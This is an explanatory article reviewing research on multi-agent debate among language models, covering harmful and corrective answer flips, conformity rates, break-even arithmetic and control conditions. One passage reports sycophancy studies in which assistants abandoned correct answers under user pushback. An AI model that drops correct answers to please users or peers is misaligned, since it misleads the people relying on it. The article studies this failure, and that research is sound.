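# How language models in group debate abandon correct answers held by a minority

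## How multi-agent debate works and how a correct answer is lost in it

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers over one or more rounds, and revise their own. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text it is given; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Each participant, or agent, is one running copy of a model. Copies of the same model can reach different answers because each picks its words partly at random. After the last round, a vote among the agents usually decides the group's answer.

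Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* as a way to get more accurate answers from existing models without retraining them. An agent may find its own mistake by comparing its working with a peer's. But an agent that began with the right answer sometimes drops it because most of its peers agree on a wrong one or because a single peer keeps repeating a wrong one. Whether debate makes a group more accurate depends on how often agents correct wrong answers, how often they abandon right ones, and whether these changes happen when the vote is close.

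### The procedure

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual form of debate step by step. In round 0, each agent answers the question alone. Its prompt, the text given to the model, contains the question and instructions to explain the answer and state it in a fixed format, such as a letter in brackets at the end, so that a program can extract it. These first answers are independent only in that no agent has seen another's reply, since copies of one model still share its blind spots.

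In round 1, each agent gets a new prompt containing the question, its own earlier reply and the other agents' replies, both reasoning and answers. Wynn and colleagues' version opens with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents". The replies follow, then a request to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine every solution including the agent's own, and "give an updated answer". If the replies are too long for the model to process together, an extra model call summarises them first.

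All the agents write their new replies at the same time, as Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) state explicitly in *Debate or Vote*. An agent in round 1 therefore responds to what its peers wrote in round 0, and sees any change in their answers only in round 2. This step then repeats. Wynn and colleagues ran two debate rounds, while Choi and colleagues tried two, three and five. At the end, a program counts the answers, and the most common one becomes the group's. With zero debate rounds, the procedure is just a vote on the first answers. That vote is the natural baseline for debate because it keeps the same agents and first answers and leaves out only the discussion.

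Small differences in the prompt change how quickly the agents agree. Du and colleagues compared a short prompt for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents" with a longer one that presented those opinions as "additional advice". The longer prompt made the agents slower to agree and improved their final answers. Both prompts include a request for an update, but neither includes grounds on which an agent should keep its current answer.

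### Where the method came from

Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, called their approach a "society of minds", after Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. They compared it to a student who solves an exam problem in two ways, trusts the results more if they match, and rechecks both if they differ. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds, with every agent a copy of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a ChatGPT model from March 2023. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% for the group on 100 arithmetic expressions, from 77.0% to 85.0% on 100 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many school and professional subjects. With samples this small, the margins of error are several percentage points. Part of any gain over a single agent also comes from taking the most common of several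 answers, which doesn't require debate.

However, they reported that on some problems every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, because the agents found faults in each other's reasoning. A vote could not have produced those right answers, and this is the best argument for letting agents talk.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, turned to debate to solve a different problem. They found that self-reflection, in which a single model is asked to criticise and improve its own answers, often achieved little. Once a model was confident in an answer, further reflection produced no new ideas, even when the answer was wrong. They named this failure "degeneration of thought" and suggested three causes: biases from training, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback.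 They hoped that peers would supply the feedback and correct the bias, and that one agent's rigidity would matter less when another disagreed with it.

One of their test questions illustrates the error. A circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the model must work out how many times the smaller circle turns. A model reflecting alone kept the obvious answer of three, which comes from dividing one circumference by the other. In debate, an opponent pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds one more turn, which makes four. On 200 counter-intuitive questions like this, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% unaided, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate.

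Their set-up differed from the standard one in that two debaters were told to argue "tit for tat" and a third model acted as judge. It is closer to the one proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two AI agents compete to convince a human judge, who picks the winner based on which agent gave the most true and useful information. Standard multi-agent debate has no judge and no sides to defend, so an agent can adopt a peer's answer without penalty, whereas a debater who switches arguments in the judged game loses.

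Liang and colleagues designed debate to counter stubbornness. Du and colleagues had already noticed the opposite trait in their agents, which they described as relatively "agreeable". Debates usually ended in agreement, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then affirmed with confidence. The two observations are compatible, because Du and colleagues found that an agent was very hard to persuade on facts where many copies of the model gave the same answer, and quick to change its answer where the copies differed. If only some of the copies hold the right answer to a question, it is by definition one on which they differ.

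### An example with five agents

Suppose five agents are told that a shop raises the price of a £50 jacket by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and are asked what the jacket costs now. The rise takes the price to £60, and the cut takes £12 off that, leaving £48. Agents A and B work this out and answer £48. Agents C, D and E reason that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out, and answer £50.

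| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £48 | £48 | £50 |
| B | £48 | £50 | £50 |
| C | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| D | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| E | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| Correct answers | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, A and B each read one reply that supports £48 and three that explain why the price must be back at £50. Only B switches to £50. In round 2, all four replies A reads give £50, including B's, and A switches too.

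B's move from £48 to £50 is a *harmful flip*, a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and so is A's one round later. If C had followed A's working and moved from £50 to £48, that would have been a *corrective flip*, a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. Choi and colleagues call these "subversion" and "correction". At the start A and B are a *correct minority*, one or more agents with the right answer facing a larger number that agree on a wrong one. The word "flip" describes only the change, not its cause, since a model that reconsiders its answer will sometimes change it even without seeing other agents' answers.

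This group would have been wrong with or without debate. A vote on the first answers would have gone three to two for £50, and the vote after debate goes five to nothing for £50. But anyone who read the first five replies would have seen that the agents disagreed. Debate could also have corrected the result if C had switched to the right answer while A and B kept theirs.

Now suppose C also starts with £48, so that three agents are right and two are wrong. A vote on the first answers would give £48. In round 1, each correct agent sees its four peers split evenly, because its own answer is not among theirs. C switches to £50, and this one harmful flip makes the majority wrong, so this time the discussion itself has produced the error. A and B are now a correct minority, as in the first example. If B also switches in round 2, the debate ends four to one for £50.

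The number of correct answers at the end of a debate equals the number at the start, minus the harmful flips, plus the corrective ones. With five agents and two competing answers, the group votes correctly when at least three final answers are correct. A group that starts with five correct answers can lose two and still vote correctly, but a group that starts with three will vote incorrectly if it loses one, unless a corrective flip makes up for it. The measured rates of the two kinds of flip are therefore not enough to determine how much accuracy a group gains or loses.

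Du and colleagues published a transcript in which two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo debated a GSM8K math problem. In the problem, Courtney says 48 people attended a concert, which overstates the true number by 20%, and the agents had to find the true number. One agent set 1.2 times the true number equal to 48 and correctly found 40. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first agent wrote that its peer had misread the percentage, but then used the peer's calculation anyway, and both agents ended on 38. The first agent gave up the correct answer even though it faced only one peer, not a majority.

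In another transcript from Du and colleagues, an agent switches from a wrong answer to the correct one. The problem describes a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One agent first answered 225, changed to 560 after reading its peer's correct solution, and reached 595 a round later. Du and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they show that agents can switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but not how often either happens.

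### Conformity and sycophancy

Psychologists studied how people in a correct minority respond to group pressure long before language models existed. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked college students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after confederates in the room had unanimously named a wrong one. His monograph *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) describes the student's position as "a minority of one against a wrong and unanimous majority". People judging alone erred less than 1% of the time, while the 123 students under pressure gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of cases. A truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of that rate, but they returned to about the old level when the partner joined the majority, which is roughly agent A's situation once B has changed. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated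 the line test in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that accounts of Asch's work usually omit that most answers stayed independent and about a quarter of his students never yielded. The parallel with debate is loose in one important respect, because Asch's confederates gave no reasons. Agents show their working, so an agent that changes its answer may be responding to an argument.

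Training may make models prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the person or agent they are talking to at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings. People choose between two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chat model towards replies that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer agreement, the chat model learns to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 rated pairs and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply won, although truthfulness also helped. They also challenged five assistants of that time with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Shapira, Benadè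 and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which light training makes a model more sycophantic, which is that replies endorsing a false belief in the prompt score higher on average than replies correcting it. Ratings do not always meet this condition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only a modest tilt towards validating replies across three collections of ratings, and the tilt was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

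All of this evidence concerns agreement with users. In Du and colleagues' procedure, an agent receives its peers' replies inside the user's message, so a habit of deferring to users could plausibly extend to peers, but that has to be tested separately.

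## Counting correct answers lost against wrong answers repaired

Over a large set of debates, models usually abandon some correct answers and repair some wrong ones. The net effect on average accuracy depends on the rate of each change and on how many answers were right at the start, because a group with mostly right answers has many to lose and few to repair.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct. Let *h* be the share of those correct answers that turn wrong by the end of the debate, and *b* the share of the wrong first answers that turn right. Harmful flips then take away *ah* and corrective flips add (1 − *a*)*b*, so:

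change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

Debate leaves accuracy unchanged when the two terms are equal, which happens when *b* is *a*/(1 − *a*) times *h*. For agents that start 80% correct, the corrective rate has to be four times the harmful rate (0.8/0.2).

If agents start with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and debate turns 5% of the right answers wrong, they lose 40 and must repair 20% of the wrong ones to stay at 80% accuracy. If they repair only 15%, they gain 30 and accuracy falls to 79%, even though the repair rate is three times the harmful rate. The ratio of repair rate to harmful rate needed to maintain accuracy is 1 at a starting accuracy of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. More accurate agents therefore need a higher ratio, though *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) found that stronger models changed their answers less often than weaker ones in the first debate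 round.

The formula also gives a minimum for the harmful rate when researchers publish only accuracies. If accuracy falls from 40% to 28%, at least 12 of every 40 right answers (30%) turned wrong, and more did if any wrong answers turned right.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) set out this decomposition for a single model correcting its own work. Its "confidence" is the chance that the model keeps a right answer (1 − *h*), and its "critique" is the chance that it fixes a wrong one (*b*). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extended the idea to many rounds. If both rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards *b*/(*b* + *h*) wherever it starts. With *h* at 5% and *b* at 20% per round, that limit is 80%, and with *b* at 15% it is 75%. The rates stayed roughly constant in the self-correction experiments, but there is less reason to expect this in debate,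 where an agent reads something different in each round as its peers change their answers.

The same arithmetic applies to group answers if *a* is the share of questions on which the first vote is correct. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts both the loss of a correct majority, which it calls a "collapse", and the repair of a wrong one, which it calls a "correction". In one run, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

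| | Final majority correct | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First majority correct | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| First majority wrong | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Eleven group answers changed between right and wrong, although accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. The group lost 3.9% of its correct majorities and repaired 10.4% of its wrong ones. The repair rate was therefore 2.6 times the loss rate, but it needed to be 3.2 times as high to keep accuracy from falling.

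### Debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral

Wynn and colleagues ran three-agent debates with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small and old models by the standards of 2026. The agents answered questions from MMLU, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The researchers drew 100 random questions from each dataset and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

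Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on CommonSenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. On the same tests, Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The table gives the accuracy of each group's vote on its first answers, then the group's accuracy after two rounds of debate.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
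| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
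| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, and rose in nine. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, given standard errors of 0.7 to 3.9 points. Accuracy for the group of three GPT agents changed by less than a point on every dataset. All the large losses were in groups with at least one Mistral agent. The largest was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, which means debate overturned at least 30% of that group's correct votes.

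Wynn and colleagues conclude that weaker agents make stronger ones perform worse, even when the stronger ones are in the majority. The evidence for this is good for Llama. Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral roughly doubles the loss from debate on each dataset, from 4.4 points to 8.0 on CommonSenseQA, from 3.8 to 8.2 on MMLU and from 3.4 to 6.8 on GSM8K. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, because two GPT agents debating with one Mistral lost no more than 2.2 points. Mixed groups also produced the biggest gains, such as the 5.6 points on MMLU for the group with one agent of each kind. But that group's two weaker members had already lowered its initial vote to 57.8%, far below GPT-4o-mini's solo score, and it finished at 63.4%, still 19 points below that score. The only mixed group to finish above a single GPT agent on any dataset was the pair of GPTs with one Llama, which did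 so by 1.4 points on GSM8K.

The researchers also tracked individual agents. Most agents that began with a wrong answer ended with one, and among agents that switched between right and wrong, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The imbalance persisted in the second round, when agents that had kept a correct answer through the first were less able to keep it.

The excess of harmful flips over corrective ones compares counts, which depend on starting accuracy, so it does not by itself show that the agents were worse at recognising right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini alone gets 93% of GSM8K right, so it would have to repair wrong answers at almost 14 times the rate at which it drops right ones to keep the two counts level. Mistral on MMLU is a much clearer failure. At 34% correct, it has about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so a corrective rate half as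 high as its harmful rate would keep the counts level, yet the vote of three Mistrals fell by 9.2 points. The excess of harmful flips also cannot hold everywhere, because six of the ten groups improved on GSM8K, which would be hard if their agents were losing more right answers than they gained.

Wynn and colleagues tried to fix the problem with an incentive, borrowing from survey research in which people gave less partisan answers to factual questions when they earned money for correct ones. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. They repeated this rule in the debate prompt. Harmful flips did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. This counts against the simplest version of the sycophancy explanation, in which an agent knows the right answer and needs only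 a reason to give it instead of agreeing. The test is weak, though, because the payoff was only a sentence in a prompt, and the new debate prompt still asked for "an updated answer".

### A larger count with the opposite balance

Li and colleagues' full collection is much larger than the GLM-4.6 run, and it contains far more corrections than collapses. It covers 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, using 14 models from seven families. Each debate had three copies of one model and lasted three rounds. Groups lost 253 correct majorities during debate. In the researchers' recalculation, keeping every group's first majority avoided 251 collapses but gave up 804 corrections, more than three for each collapse avoided.

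Harder questions are part of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Wynn and colleagues' models, began with a correct majority on only 50.7% of these questions and then lost 8.5% of those majorities. Because it started with almost as many wrong majorities as correct ones, it needed to repair only 8.7% of the wrong ones to offset the loss.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Li and colleagues averaged the share of correct majorities lost across the models in each family. The average was zero for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Google, 1.5% for OpenAI and 2.2% for Anthropic, compared with 8.5% for Meta, 10.2% for Microsoft's Phi and 25.1% for Alibaba's Qwen. The six Qwen models ranged from 5% to 48%, so a family average can be a poor guide to a single model. How often a model revises its answers does not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost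 the same rate, yet Llama lost correct majorities four times as often.

The count of corrections is probably somewhat too high. When three agents give three different answers, there is no majority, so the researchers' program picks the answer that comes first alphabetically. These ties affected about 10% of the majorities in the part of the data where the researchers counted them. Some "corrections" will therefore have started from a three-way split in which one agent was right, rather than from a majority that agreed on a wrong answer.

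### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

In a real debate, the mix of right and wrong peers varies from question to question. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, controlled this mix by writing the peers' messages themselves. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw one-line messages from six invented peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. They told the model it could keep or change its answer. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets, and ran everything three times.

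The six peers came in three arrangements. In the mixed one, three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. In the other two, all six agreed, either on the correct answer or on one wrong answer picked at random. Across the four models and seven datasets, models that started out right dropped their answer 15.6% of the time with mixed peers and 62.9% of the time when all six peers were wrong. Models that started out wrong moved to the correct answer 32.7% of the time with mixed peers and 51.5% of the time when all six were right. Unanimity raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by 47.3 percentage points and the rate of correcting wrong ones by 18.8. The paper's title is based on this difference.

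The averages conceal very different models. These are the rates in percent, with the rise in brackets:

| Model | Harmful flips, mixed → all wrong | Corrective flips, mixed → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 (+91.4) | 55.6 → 98.2 (+42.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 (+61.8) | 44.0 → 59.0 (+15.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 (+9.6) | 24.4 → 39.9 (+15.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 (+7.9) | 3.2 → 5.0 (+1.8) |

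Qwen almost always followed a unanimous group, whether the group was right or wrong. Its corrective rate rose less than its harmful rate only because it was already at 55.6% with mixed peers and could not exceed 100%. Mistral's results contradict the title, since unanimity raised its corrective rate more than its harmful rate. Mistral also gave up a correct answer about half the time when three of the six peers supported that answer, so much of its switching had little to do with a majority. Gemma hardly moved, and most of the headline gap comes from Qwen and Llama.

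The baseline also favours the correct answer, because three of the six peers give it and the other three all disagree with one another. A model that starts out wrong therefore already has three correct peers, and unanimity only raises that number to six. When the peers are unanimously wrong, a model that starts out right loses all three supporters and faces six opponents who agree on a single rival answer. This is a bigger change, so it should have a bigger effect. A fairer baseline would have peers who express no opinion. Qu and colleagues ran that condition and found that 25.3% of answers changed, but they did not report harmful and corrective flips separately.

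Comparing the unanimous conditions directly avoids the baseline problem and leaves a much smaller gap, with a harmful rate of 62.9% and a corrective rate of 51.5%. But the harmful rate comes from questions the model could answer by itself, and the corrective rate from questions it had just got wrong, which are harder on the whole. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their follow-up results helps to address it. When the model's initial answer was wrong, it switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time if all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and 52.7% of the time if all six gave the correct one. The second figure includes prompts with a job title such as "team leader" beside one peer's name. On equally hard questions, a unanimous group was therefore about as persuasive when wrong as when right. The first figure is probably an underestimate, because the peers' wrong answer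 was picked at random and would sometimes have matched the model's own, leaving it nothing to switch to, so some of the asymmetry may be real.

The peers also gave no reasons, which limits their ability to correct a model more than their ability to mislead it. Six votes for another option may be enough to make a model doubt its answer, but they do not help it solve a problem it could not solve before. Even when all six peers chose the correct answer, about a fifth of the initially wrong answers changed to a different wrong one. In an ordinary debate, a sound derivation might persuade an agent that a letter alone would not, but so might a fluent, mistaken one.

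Two common prompting methods made the models less likely to change their answers, whether their peers were wrong or right. Asking a model to reason step by step cut harmful flips from 63.9% to 36.5% when all its peers were wrong, but it also cut corrective flips from 52.7% to 32.5% when all its peers were right. Asking it at the end to reflect on the conversation lowered the same two rates to 41.2% and 33.4%, mainly because models went back to their first answers.

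Even if models are easier to mislead than to correct, debate could still make agents more accurate on average, because they may have more chances to be corrected than misled. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that a given agent is right while both its peers are wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The chance that it is wrong while both peers are right is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. At the flip rates Qu and colleagues report for unanimous peers, harmful flips would lower average accuracy by about 2.0 points and corrective flips would raise it by about 6.6. However, copies of one model share some of the same weaknesses, so a right agent faces a wrong majority more often than this calculation implies. None of these flips would change the group's answer, because the two peers already form the majority.

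### What each percentage is a percentage of

The same set of flips can yield very different rates. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 first answers are right. Suppose debate causes 40 harmful flips and 40 corrective ones. Suppose also that 80 of the right answers came from agents in a correct minority, and that 32 of the harmful flips were among those 80.

| Harmful flips counted among | Rate |
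|---|---|
| All 1,000 first answers | 4% |
| The 800 right first answers | 5% |
| The 80 right answers held by a minority | 32 of 80, or 40% |
| The 80 flips in either direction | 50% |

All four rates describe a debate that left average accuracy exactly where it was. Only the 5% can go into the formula as *h*.

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated two rates for agents in the minority: how often those with the right answer adopted a wrong majority's answer by the next round, and how often those with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority's answer. Their standard debates had three copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each with a different persona, such as a "rigorous formalist" for mathematics. They used 400 questions each from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

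| Dataset | Right agent joins wrong majority | Wrong agent joins right majority | Accuracy of a vote without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 65.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% | 74.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 79.3% | 74.0% | 68.8% |

A correct minority gave way in about a fifth to a half of cases, but a wrong minority gave way more often on every dataset. Qu and colleagues found the reverse imbalance, and question difficulty may again partly explain the difference. When only one copy is wrong, the other two got the question right, so it tends to be an easier one. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answers came from the harder questions. Wu and colleagues' agents could also read each other's reasoning.

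These rates apply to a single step from one round to the next. An agent that holds out once is counted again in the next round if it is still outnumbered. With two such steps and a constant rate of 43.3%, about 68% of correct minorities on GSM8K would give way by the end. That rate must rest on few cases, since a group that is right on 93.5% of 400 questions ends up wrong on only 26. Wu and colleagues do not report how many correct minorities there were, and differences of several points between datasets may be noise.

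On TruthfulQA, wrong minorities switched to the majority's answer almost twice as often as correct ones, yet the group was 5.2 points less accurate after debate than a vote without debate. The two rates cannot explain that loss. In a group of three, a minority is one agent against two, so if that agent joins the others, the vote goes from 2–1 to 3–0 and the winning answer stays the same. The loss must have come from agents leaving a correct majority, or from questions on which all three had given different answers, and neither rate includes those cases.

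*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a similar gap between a high flip rate and a small change in accuracy. It used small language models to judge whether another model's solution to a problem was correct, given the reference answer. In one set-up, three copies of Qwen3-4B gave their verdicts, criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as they agreed. In cases where the judges disagreed at first, wrong peers persuaded a correct judge to change its verdict 35–40% of the time. However, accuracy was 87.04%, only 0.77 points below the 87.81% of a single Qwen3-4B judge.

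The 35–40% loss rate applies only to cases where the three judges disagreed at the start. When they agreed, the debate ended at once and no judge could flip. If, say, 5% of cases were split, the losses would affect at most 2% of all verdicts, before counting any that the debate repaired. Laddha and colleagues describe the correct judge as facing two opposing arguments, so a vote on the first verdicts would often have gone against that judge anyway.

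Researchers can also calculate the share of changed answers that are correct. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a panel of debating models with a single reference model on checking claims against a source text. Of the panel's changed labels, 54.3% were correct on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. When there are only two possible labels, a share above 50% means a net gain in accuracy and a share below 50% means a net loss, whatever the starting accuracy. The share doesn't show the size of the gain or loss, because it leaves out answers that stayed the same. Switching to a different reference model reversed several of the study's comparisons, so debate may not be the cause of these changes.

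*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a group that lost accuracy in debate even though it started with few correct answers to lose. Ten agents running Ministral-3-8B worked on 300 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more awkward numbers. Their accuracy fell from 27.7% in the first round to 18.3% in the second, which means the group lost at least a third of its correct answers. Starting from 27.7%, it would have broken even with a corrective rate of about two-fifths of the harmful rate. By the end, the group was wrong on 238 problems, and on about half of those at least one agent had been right in the first round.

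## How many changes of answer the other agents cause

An agent that drops a right answer after reading its peers' responses might have dropped it anyway, by chance or because the request for "an updated answer" suggested that the first one was wrong. A raw flip rate, the share of answers that change between rounds, includes both these changes and the ones the peers caused. Wynn and colleagues counted flips this way and had no agents reconsider alone for comparison, so their results show that debating agents lost right answers but not that the peers were the reason.

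To separate the effect of the other agents from the effect of reconsidering, researchers add a *second look without peers*, in which an agent is also asked to reconsider but doesn't see the others' replies. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used the same agents, questions and number of rounds in both conditions, so that extra thinking time could not explain a difference. If 30% of answers change in debate and 25% change without peers, debate has raised the share of changed answers by only 5 percentage points.

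Adding a control in which agents reconsider alone can change an experiment's conclusion. In *The Cost of Consensus*, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answering once got 25.6% of GSM-Hard problems right, and ten copies that debated and then voted got 58.8%. But ten copies that reconsidered alone and then voted got 61.0%, so the improvement over a single copy did not require debate.

### Three versions of the second round

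*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in the most detail. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 first answers. Only 36.9% of these were right, compared with 75.1% over all the questions. The copies ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so when they disagreed, the model was usually close to undecided.

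Each agent then went through three versions of the next round, all starting from the same first answer:

- In the second look without peers, it saw the question and its own earlier answer, with a request to reconsider.
- In the answers-only version, it also saw which options its four peers had chosen.
- In the full version, it saw the peers' reasoning as well.

Answers changed in 37.0% of pairs in the second look, in 46.9% when the agent saw its peers' answers, and in 50.6% when it saw their reasoning. No version included the agent's own earlier reasoning, so in the full version an agent read only the four arguments by others. This may make peers more persuasive than in ordinary debate, where the agent's earlier reply stays in the prompt.

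Because every agent went through all three versions, Hao and colleagues could sort the pairs by what it took to change the answer. An agent that changed its answer when it took a second look alone counts as unstable, whatever it did in the other two versions. An agent that kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only version counts as a case of conformity. An agent that kept its answer in both of those versions and switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning falls into a third category.

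| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | about 453 | 727 | about 743 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer on seeing answers only | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held out until it saw peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Kept its answer in all three versions | 1,687 | – | – | – |
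| Other | 143 | – | – | – |

(The two approximate counts follow from the accuracy figures and the number of right agents that stayed stable.)

Of the 3,277 agents whose answers were stable when they worked alone, 960 adopted a peer's answer, a conformity rate of 29.3%. Counting every move to a peer's answer as conformity would have given 2,141 cases. Counting only the stable agents also reduces the number of harmful flips from 501 to 295.

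Among the conforming agents, corrective flips slightly outnumbered harmful ones, making up 54.2% of the two combined (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 57.9%). The June 2026 version of the paper called 63.6% of these agents' changes of answer harmful, but the revised counts give that figure only if the 316 moves between two wrong answers count as harmful. Among the agents that had held out longest, reasoning led to more harmful flips than corrective ones, 166 to 146, though a gap of 20 is small for counts of this size.

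Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on three other tests. They also ran it with two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus, on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Corrective flips equalled or outnumbered harmful ones every time, but the margin was often small (40 to 39 for DeepSeek on MMLU-Pro, 39 to 37 for Qwen). Only the main GPT-4o result is large enough to rule out an even split.

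### What peers added to accuracy

On the 1,040 disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents took a second look alone, and to 45.9% when they saw their peers' full replies. Peers added 3.7 points, or about 190 right answers. Only about 65 of these came from agents that kept their answers when alone, since peers' replies caused roughly 445 corrective flips and 380 harmful ones among them. Most of the rest must have come from agents that also changed their answers without peers. The strict definition of conformity excludes those agents, yet they seem to have gained the most from peers' replies, perhaps because advice helps undecided agents more.

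The vote was as accurate after the second look as after the full exchange. Over all 4,900 questions, it scored 76.2% on the first answers and 77.4% after either one.

Other comparisons with the same control have favoured either private revision or debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, private revision matched or beat debate for all three models, though not significantly for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues found the reverse in a follow-up to their large count, where they started every condition from the same saved first answers. Private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate across 12 settings. But much of this gap came from tied votes, which they scored as wrong and which were more common after private revision. When they instead gave tied votes the average credit of a random pick, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 against it. So peers helped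 in those groups in good part by getting agents to agree on some answer, where agents working alone would have stayed split.

### How far the control can be trusted

A single second look is an imperfect test of stability. Suppose every agent had the same 37% chance of changing its answer each time it was asked, regardless of its peers. The second look would exclude 37% of the agents at random, and 37% of those left would still change in the next condition. The test works because real instability is less evenly spread than this, but some of the 960 conforming agents probably still changed by chance to an answer that matched a peer's. Conversely, an agent that changed by chance in the second look counts as unstable even if its peers would have swayed it.

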